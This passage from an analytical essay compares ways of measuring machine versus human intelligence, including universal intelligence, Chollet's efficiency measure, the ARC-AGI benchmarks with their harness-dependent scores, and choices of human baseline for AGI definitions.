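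The result about dominance has a simpler explanation. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where they diverge, then gives reward forever after one agent's action and never after the other's. Another environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore earns more in some environment, and because the overall score is weighted, enough weight on the right environment puts either agent first. Universal intelligence gives a total order for each reference machine, but for any two agents that earn different rewards in some environment, which one ranks higher depends on the machine.

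### Replies to the result

One objection is that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. No one would sensibly choose a programming language in which the shortest program describes a trap for one particular agent. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define this by favouring machines that other machines can simulate with short translators. His method required a stable probability distribution over all the machines, and no such distribution exists.

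Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The restriction also may not exclude the harmful machines. Suppose a machine keeps AIXI to a routine as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator that runs the standard machine's programs on this one is at most 10 bits long. The translator in the other direction is roughly as long as a description of the standard machine, the routine and the threshold, which isn't long if the routine is "do nothing".

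A commenter on the forum discussion *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* thinks there is no single correct prior, and recommends giving the agent a long learning phase in which an operator forces it to try various actions. With enough experience, agents that started from different priors should come to agree. This is a reasonable way to build a better agent, since Leike and Hutter also attribute the problem to AIXI exploring too little. They point to a variant that explores more and eventually does well on average with any reference machine, although it has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

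Neither remedy fixes the measure, because the score is a sum over environments, and its weights still depend on the reference machine however well the agents have learned. Testing agents only on environments consistent with a long shared history on Earth would probably make the choice of machine matter less. But the score would then measure success only in our world, and people would have to agree on what to include in the history.

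The theorems show that some universal machines produce absurd rankings. They don't show that the ranking of any particular pair of agents would differ between ordinary programming languages, and Legg and Hutter report that the ranking of their simple agents wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. I expect a person to rank above an agent that acts at random under most ordinary languages. Comparing a person with a modern AI system is harder, because each has strengths the other lacks, and there is no similar reason to expect the same ranking across languages.

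### No free lunch

Some critics object that no agent can be generally intelligent, citing David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If all eight possible strings count equally, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next whatever the agent has seen, so every strategy is right half the time. If instead 000 and 111 each have a quarter of the weight and the other six strings share the remaining half equally, an agent that predicts a repeat of the last digit is right two-thirds of the time, and one that always predicts a change is right one-third of the time.

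Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. This is correct, but with equal weights all agents would score the same, so both the preference for simple environments and the reference machine that defines "simple" need justification.

Leike and Hutter also found reference machines that restore the tie, at least for agents with a finite lifetime. Suppose an agent has two actions and lives for 100 turns. Every program on such a machine begins with 100 extra bits, each of which determines whether to swap the two actions on one of the turns. Every combination of swaps has the same weight, so each environment that rewards "left" on some turn has an equally weighted counterpart that rewards "right" on that turn. All agents therefore get the same score. The machine is again contrived, and a longer lifetime would require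 a new one.

### Votes instead of weights

Alexander's comparison of agents needs no numerical weights, because it treats an infinite list of environments as voters and uses a free ultrafilter to determine which groups of voters decide the result. For any two agents, it either ranks one above the other or declares them equal, and adding a new agent never changes the order of the others.

The size of a win makes no difference. Earning 10,000 more units of reward in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant doesn't change the task.

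Ignoring size also gives his comparisons a property that averages lack. Suppose a team of two agents lets one member handle every even-numbered environment and the other every odd-numbered one. On an average, two better agents can make a worse team:

| | Even-numbered | Odd-numbered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C and D (each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A on even, B on odd | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
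| C on even, D on odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the first observation decides which member of a team takes over. Alexander proves that, under his comparisons, if A ranks above C and B ranks above D, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of C and D.

Alexander has defined a family of orders, one for each choice of list and ultrafilter. If one agent wins in all the even-numbered environments and another in all the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second. All free ultrafilters agree only when one agent wins in all but finitely many environments on the list. The choice of ultrafilter plays much the same role as the choice of reference machine. Alexander suggests that it could represent hidden assumptions about intelligence, such as how much we dislike risk. He also considers the comparison unsuitable for humans, because it treats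 agents as fixed, and people change from one task to the next.

In separate work, Alexander proposed a measure for idealised agents that only know mathematical facts. It scores an agent by how large an ordinal the agent can recognise from a program describing that ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones, and any two different ordinals can be ranked by size. The measure therefore gives a total order without weights, but only for one narrow kind of knowledge.

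### A continuum that nobody can measure

No one can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A search may find shorter and shorter programs that describe an environment, but an even shorter one may still be running, and there is no general way to know whether it will ever produce the right output. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can approximate it even by making a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action. A program can do this for a version of AIXI that comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward.

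Legg and Hutter respond that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. That is fair, but anyone who ranks a real person against a real machine is therefore using an approximation, with its own choice of environments and weights.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure more loosely in *From AGI to ASI*. They describe a continuum of machine intelligence from human-level AGI through superintelligence to AIXI. They say that their use of the score is "not literal" and is meant to give some formal grounding to the idea of doing well on larger and larger classes of tasks. Because the score is continuous, they argue, they don't need to specify exactly where AGI or superintelligence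 begins, provided the gap between them is large.

They acknowledge most of the difficulties. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they think it should be compared with a model's design and training method, or else the trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. They note that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, although researchers often treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They also expect real systems to have uneven capabilities even if the score rises smoothly with computing power.

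Whether the possible scores form a continuous range also depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe one that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores below 0.001 or above 0.999.

Genewein and colleagues could make most of their argument without the score. They define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Such a system would rank above a typical person on almost any reasonable weighting of those tasks, whether or not there is a continuum. The score would matter more for ranking systems that do better on some tasks and worse on others, but a score that isn't meant literally can't be used to rank them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the tasks to those of current or future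 human interest. This would make the score more relevant to people, but it would then depend on human choices.

### Tests that try to leave humans out

Legg and Hutter suggest an approximate test that generates random programs as environments, lets agents interact with them, and weights the results by the length of each program. Testers could replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run.

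José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which predates universal intelligence, uses such a measure to set the difficulty of letter sequences. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between one series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and another that skips forwards (a, c, e, g). Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only has to predict what comes next, not act.

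In 2026 Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a related test in *Nature Communications*. In an interview with Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. It would fail to predict only random events. He treats compression as a central sign of intelligence, because a scientific theory is a short description of many observations. For example, a few laws of motion can reproduce most of a long table of planetary positions.

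The team tested leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on abstracting models from data, solving inverse problems (working back from data to the process that produced them), and predicting and generating short sequences. Newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil attributes this to developers optimising their models for tests based on human intelligence, which makes the models look intelligent without improving the deeper ability these tasks require.

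That is possible, but the result could also mean that the test omits abilities in which the newer models have improved. Zenil himself says that recent systems have solved decades-old mathematical problems very creatively, though he partly credits the symbolic reasoning tools attached to them. Falling scores on sequences and improving results in mathematics are what we would expect if the two depend on partly different abilities, and neither result shows which abilities deserve more weight.

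The test also depends on a human choice about which tasks count. Zenil deliberately left out social intelligence, at which he thinks people may be better, and concentrated on abilities that are useful in science, which is a defensible choice for a scientist. His definition also requires a superintelligence to be flawless, which no human is. A machine could therefore outperform every person on every task in the test and still fall short of superintelligence, so we can't use the definition to determine when machines have overtaken people.

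## Intelligence as efficiency of learning

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the ability to acquire skills efficiently. A system's present skills are poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore thinks it is a mistake to measure only what a system can do, as IQ tests, capability indices and universal intelligence do, and ignore how it gained that ability.

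A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which is good evidence that they could learn many other things. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using knowledge its programmers had written into it, rather than learning chess as a person does. Chollet credits the intelligence to the programmers and considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

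Training data can have the same effect. A program could store a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and respond to each new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could beat every human player, but a small change in the rules might make all its stored moves useless. In 2019, Chollet thought the neural networks of the day were much like this program.

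### Difficulty divided by priors and experience

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", where the scope is the set of tasks that the comparison covers. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test requires beyond what was enough to do well in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

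Suppose a task has a difficulty of 100. Learner A reaches the required skill with priors of 90 and experience of 10, so it scores 100 / (90 + 10) = 1.0. Learner B has priors of 10 but needs experience of 190, so it scores 100 / (10 + 190) = 0.5, which means it used its information half as efficiently as A.

The full formula uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors, experience and difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of this program that the system's initial state supplies, so they range from 0 to 1. Experience is the sum of the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step, divided by the program's length. If one learner absorbs a lesson in 10 steps and another in 100, the formula counts 10 steps for the first and 100 for the second. Difficulty is the share of the program that is missing from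 both the initial state and the simplest program that would have done best in training. Chollet also multiplies each task's result by the required skill and by the value we place on the task, which he accepts is subjective.

In this version, priors count against a learner twice. They increase the denominator, and they reduce the difficulty because the system doesn't have to work out what it already knows. With priors of 0.9, A's difficulty is at most 0.1, so its score (leaving out skill and value) is at most 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. B's priors of 0.1 allow a difficulty of up to 0.9 and a score of up to 0.9 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.45. B can therefore rank above A, although the simplified formula puts A first. Chollet intends part of this effect, since a system that starts with the answer shows no intelligence by producing it. But two reasonable ways of penalising prior knowledge can rank the same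 systems in opposite orders.

### When a comparison is fair

No program can calculate these lengths in general, and Chollet considers it impractical to put a number on everything a system knows beforehand. For comparisons between humans and machines, he therefore sets three conditions:

- Both can learn the same scope of tasks.
- The comparison uses a fixed threshold of skill that both can reach, such as the level of a human expert.
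- Both start with similar priors.

The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the threshold.

For the third condition, Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, people are born with basic assumptions about objects, small numbers, geometry, and agents that pursue goals. A fair test would require these assumptions and nothing that people learn later, such as language or the meaning of an arrow.

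The conditions leave many pairs of systems unranked, because two systems often can't learn the same tasks. Skill above the threshold also doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a machine needs a million practice games to reach expert level and eventually beats everyone, while a human expert needed ten thousand games to reach that level. If their priors were similar, the human ranks as more intelligent. A machine with this pattern of learning and skill in every field would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but less intelligent than humans by Chollet's.

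Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on one absolute scale. He limits the scope to human tasks because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

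### Rate of improvement and use of resources

Wang draws a similar distinction between a system's problem-solving ability at time *t*, *S*(*t*), and the rate at which that ability changes, *S*′(*t*). An ordinary program may have high ability, but its rate is zero because it always handles the same input in the same way. A conventional machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. An adaptive system, which is what Wang wants NARS to be, keeps improving at a roughly constant rate. He calls the ability "skill" and thinks the rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

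Wang suggests that people confuse the two because humans start life with similar abilities. If two people start with equal ability, the one who is ahead at 30 has learned faster on average. Computer programs have no common starting level, so a high score doesn't show how quickly a program learned, or whether it learned at all.

He also points out that IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age, multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125, and had in a sense developed 25% faster than average. But modern IQ scores are ranks, so this supports his view of early tests more than his view of current ones.

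Comparing rates of learning requires an interval scale, not just an order of levels. The rate also depends on running speed. A program that plays a thousand games while a person plays one may improve faster per hour but more slowly per game. Chollet's formula avoids this dependence on speed because it counts information instead of time.

Yudkowsky's broader measure divides a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses. Optimisation power is higher when fewer of the possible outcomes are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieves. If only one outcome in 1,024 is, the system has exercised 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2^10 = 1,024. Yudkowsky wants this efficiency to extend across many domains, which excludes a chess program. But a system could score well without learning anything new, and we would have to choose which resources to count, such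 as time, energy or computing power.

### What to count as priors and experience

Deciding what to include in the denominator is the hardest part of applying Chollet's definition. Suppose the first calculation overlooked 150 units of relevant knowledge that learner A got from evolution or pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large collection of text. A's priors then total 240 units, and the order reverses.

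| Learner | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as first counted | 100 | 90 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 190 | 0.5 |
| A, with the overlooked knowledge | 100 | 240 | 10 | 0.4 |

This example works only with the simplified formula, because priors can't exceed 1 in the full version. The simplified formula adds priors and experience, so the result is the same whichever of the two we call pretraining, but it does depend on how far back we start counting.

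| Start counting at | Language model | Human adult |
|---|---|---|
| The start of the test | What it observes during the test | What they observe during the test |
| The start of training or life | Also its pretraining and later training | Also childhood, school, work and games |
| The origin of the design | Also its developers' choices | Also evolution |

Counting experience only from the start of the test is the most practical choice, but it favours whichever side is better prepared. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, a million times as long as a seven-minute puzzle. A large language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet counts only relevant information, and nobody knows how much of the person's or the model's past experience is relevant to a puzzle that is new to both.

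If we count experience from the start of training or life, we leave out what people inherit from evolution. Chollet replies that evolution passes on very little information, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time. We also share most of our core knowledge with other primates. This is a good reason to think we inherit few facts, but a small amount of the right information could replace an enormous amount of experience.

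Chollet doesn't penalise a system for having priors about how to learn, such as an expectation that events have causes, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. The same reasoning should apply to pretraining, to the extent that it teaches a model how to learn. Chollet concedes that the boundary between knowledge and learning ability is subjective. For example, the brain's mechanisms for navigation could count as knowledge about space or as a way of learning about new places. Someone who treats most of what people inherit as learning ability, and most of pretraining as knowledge, will probably conclude that people learn far more efficiently than models. The opposite classification could favour the model.

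### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his own test to limit the problem by requiring few priors and making every task new. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three coloured grids and what each turns into. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. A rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a shape until it touches another.

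The test was hard for machines for several years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and the best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. The winning team in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

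The foundation believes that leading models have since gained skill at these puzzles through training too, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can get a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would leave few puzzles unfamiliar to the model. The foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't show how much that helped.

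A much smaller model shows how hard it is to judge efficiency from a score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model that the technology company trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. It received far less information than a large language model does, but its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it and trained it on altered copies of the examples, so some of the efficiency came from their choices rather than from the model's learning. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

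### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels combine the rules in harder ways, which tests whether the player can turn discoveries into efficient plans.

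The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes compared with people playing for the first time. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap for systems that beat the human figure. If people need 10 actions, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise inefficiency more heavily. Without the square, the system that needed 20 actions would score 50%.

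The foundation set the human figures by paying members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. It recorded 486 people attempting 414 candidate games, with ten people on each game. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The human figure for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't affect the figure.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, although six or more solved many of them. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all or would score 100%. Someone who matched the human figure on half of the levels, by weight, and took twice as many actions on the rest would score 62.5%.

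Early results strongly favoured people. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 preview, the best AI system scored 12.58%, while more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games. That system was built for the competition and chose its moves by searching. General-purpose models did much worse. When the full test appeared, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

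### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory and sets the format of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a test in which the model kept its reasoning and condensed older material when the record grew too long. In this test, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

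When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation published results under both kinds of condition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these as the best scores:

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when long | 99.9% | $18,817 |

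The large difference comes mostly from memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still far above Sol's score.

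ARC Prize says that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard one is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface. The adapter seems closer to the conditions under which people played, since they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes. The 99.9% score is therefore probably more informative for comparing Astra with people, although it measures the model together with its memory system.

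Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize attributes part of this success to the way Astra writes down a game's rules as compact logical statements and then plans in its own shorthand. This is the kind of learning from little experience that Chollet had in mind, and it contradicts the claim that current models can only copy moves they have seen in similar situations.

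ARC Prize nonetheless states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack. Wang had made a related complaint that the original ARC puzzles were too specific and too focused on vision to compare systems as different as NARS.

A high score can also depend heavily on the people who prepare a system for the test. The foundation found that a harness designed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concludes from the success that models can read the grids well enough but lack good strategies. By contrast, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because the harness let the model run code to pick out and transform information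 from earlier frames, which may have helped it perceive the game as well as plan. If perception is the main obstacle, low scores partly reflect the difficulty of reading a picture as thousands of numbers, which human players didn't have to do.

### Efficient in actions, but at what cost?

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. That is reasonable if learning means discovering the rules of a new game through play. But the score doesn't count computation, so a system can consider thousands of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. Astra's results in the standard harness suggest that more thinking can replace some experience. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored higher and cost about half as much, because it needed fewer actions.

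On Yudkowsky's measure, the ranking of Astra and people might be different, because people cost less per game. The $18,817 run covered 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about $0.0007 as electricity, which makes Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. The foundation paid its players roughly $20 for each game they solved, which makes Astra about 17 times as expensive. Neither comparison is quite fair, since OpenAI's prices also cover hardware and profit, and AI prices may fall quickly.

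The action count also leaves out everything that happened before the test. Astra may have become better at learning in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar games. The foundation tries to prevent such training by keeping its test games private and different from the public ones, but it can't inspect all of a developer's training data. A new set of games with very different rules would be a useful check, because a general improvement in learning should carry over to them.

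Human players had preparation too. The foundation avoids language, cultural symbols and close copies of existing games, but many adults have played enough video games to expect that levels get harder and that some objects are dangerous. Astra and the players who completed the games meet Chollet's first two conditions reasonably well, since both could learn these games and reach the end of each level. We don't know whether they meet the third, because nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge either brought to the test. The results are good evidence that Astra, once trained, needs fewer actions than most people to learn games of this kind, but they don't show whether Astra or the human players needed less information to get that far.

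## Which human, which machine and with what resources

The human figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from members of the public playing each game for the first time. Professional game testers, or a team of players sharing what they noticed, would probably have needed fewer actions, and GPT-6 Astra's lead would have been smaller. Even on one agreed task, the result can depend on which humans and which machine are compared, and on what help each side has.

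Company definitions of AGI rarely settle these points. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform "humans" at most economically valuable work, and Google's requires AI at least as capable as "humans" at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, a group, or all of humanity. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a more specific test, which he calls the "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes it for a job if an employer hires the AI without knowing it is one, so the AI is compared with the other applicants.

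### From the median adult to the whole species

Suppose people's scores on some task follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score a machine has to beat depends on how many people we choose the human champion from.

| Human champion | Typical score |
|---|---|
| A median adult | 50 |
| The better of two adults | 56 |
| The best of ten | 65 |
| The best of 1,000 | 82 |
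| The best of 8 billion | about 114 |

A machine that scores 80 is ahead of 99.9% of people but far behind the best person alive. The last figure is only a rough guide, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the middle.

Comparing a machine only with trained people also makes a given percentile harder to reach. Suppose one adult in ten plays chess and a program beats half of those players. The program is at the 50th percentile of players but the 95th percentile of adults, assuming that everyone who doesn't play would lose to it.

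An organisation can outperform its best member because its members can divide the work and check one another. How much this helps depends on the task. Ten thousand people are no better at a ten-second sum than the quickest of them, but no engineer could design every part of an airliner alone.

Some recent benchmarks compare AI systems with the best of a few experts. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score.

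This rule can put a machine at a disadvantage even when it is as good as the people it is compared with. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents for business tasks, also had two people attempt each task, and its AI agent trailed the better human attempt on most of them. But if the agent and the two people were equally able, each would have a one-in-three chance of coming first, so the agent would trail the better person about two-thirds of the time. The benchmark's conclusion that neither side is consistently ahead is more informative than the agent's record against the better person.

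Taking the best attempt on each task also creates a composite human who may not exist, like the one in Good's definition. Using medians can do the same. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would give each system a percentile in each of ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. One profile they describe is above the human median in all ten.

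Few people are at least as good as the median person at everything. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, as in the model used earlier for dominance, only about one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. About one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, which is another of the profiles. A machine that is "as good as the median person at everything" is therefore better than the median person overall.

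### Time, tools and motivation

People's performance also depends on how testers treat them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, developers should report how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe how they motivated the participants. People who are bored or short of time perform below their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

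The people whose work METR's time horizon is based on were skilled, but they often failed at longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at very short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at two sets of mostly longer ones. If "human level" on the longer tasks means what a typical attempt by such a professional achieves, it is a 51% success rate. The standard is much higher if it means that some professional can do the task, given enough time and reason to finish.

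The comparison also depends on which tools people may use, because the best tools now include AI. Participants in AppSci-Bench could use the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, so the test compared an AI agent with people assisted by an AI. TasteVal gave both sides the same AI model to write code but did not let people use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The first kind of comparison is more useful to an employer deciding whether to replace staff, since the staff will have the assistant at work. The second gives a better idea of what people contribute themselves.

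Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the machine, but they acknowledge that this can change what a test measures. If an AI system can search the internet, a quiz about historical events no longer tests its memory. Giving the human participants a search engine creates equal conditions, but the quiz then tests how well both sides search.

### Which machine

The machine in the comparison may be a single model, a model with its harness, many copies of a model, or the best of all AI systems at a given date. Results for one of these often don't apply to the others. For example, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from running the same model in two harnesses.

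Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a model without its tools may perform quite differently from the product people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. That seems acceptable when the goal is to predict what a system will do in use. Someone who wants to know whether a new model learns better than an old one should instead test both with the same tools and surrounding software.

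A developer can run as many copies of a model as it can afford. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, at least one of 50 copies will succeed 99.5% of the time. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof in mathematics, so failed attempts cost only money, but nobody may know for years which of 50 business plans was best. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so the machine in their comparison can be as large as an organisation.

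### "Every" and "some"

Two claims that sound alike are easy to confuse when "AI" means all AI systems together:

- For every task, some machine beats the best human at it.
- Some machine beats the best human at every task.

Suppose the only tasks are playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and the only machines are AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which Genewein and colleagues describe as superhuman in single domains. Each task then has a machine that outperforms humans. But no single machine outperforms humans at both tasks, because AlphaGo can't predict the shape of a protein and AlphaFold can't play Go. A chart that compares the best AI score on each benchmark with a human score can support only the claim that each benchmark has some machine that outperforms humans, unless one system holds all the records.

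A programmer could make the second claim true for these two tasks by putting both systems in one package with a switch that sends each problem to the right one. This is much harder with thousands of specialist systems, because the package has to identify what kind of problem it faces, and most jobs mix several kinds. A drug researcher who predicts a protein's shape must also decide which experiment to run next and persuade colleagues to pay for it. If such mixtures count as tasks, even the first claim requires machines that can handle them.

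The order of the words matters on the human side too. Imagine a machine that scores 80 on each of ten tasks, and ten specialists who each score 95 on their own task and 40 on the others. On every task, some human beats the machine, but each specialist beats it on only one task and loses to it on the other nine. Readers can agree on these scores and still reach different conclusions. One who compares the machine with the best expert in each field will conclude that it is below human level everywhere, while one who compares it with the experts as individuals will conclude that it is more capable than any of them.

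### What the level schemes fix

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed the best-known scheme for grading AI against humans. It has two dimensions, performance and generality. A system at the lowest performance level, "Emerging", is roughly as good as an unskilled human. The next three require it to reach a percentile among skilled adults:

- "Competent" is the 50th percentile.
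- "Expert" is the 90th.
- "Virtuoso" is the 99th.

"Superhuman" systems outperform all humans. On the other dimension, a system is either narrow or general.

Separating the dimensions prevents confusing "every" with "some". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's examples, which place Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the "Virtuoso Narrow" category and leave "Virtuoso AGI" empty, since no collection of narrow systems can fill it. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the AI systems of about 2024 count only as "Emerging AGI" under the scheme.

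The scheme doesn't specify who counts as skilled or how many tasks a general system has to master. In the chess example above, the program is Competent if everyone who knows the rules counts as skilled, but it might lose to nearly all tournament players. Similarly, "most tasks" would allow a Virtuoso AGI to be hopeless at 40% of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as either narrow or general, and propose five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. That is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how to count tasks.

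*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares machines with a "well-educated adult". To count as AGI, a system must have cognitive abilities at least as broad and as strong as that adult's. The paper scores systems in ten domains, worth 10 points each, which come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
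|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57% (Fourati gives 58) is the share of the available points it earned, not the share of adults it outperforms. The scores are too old to be a guide to the leading models of late 2026.

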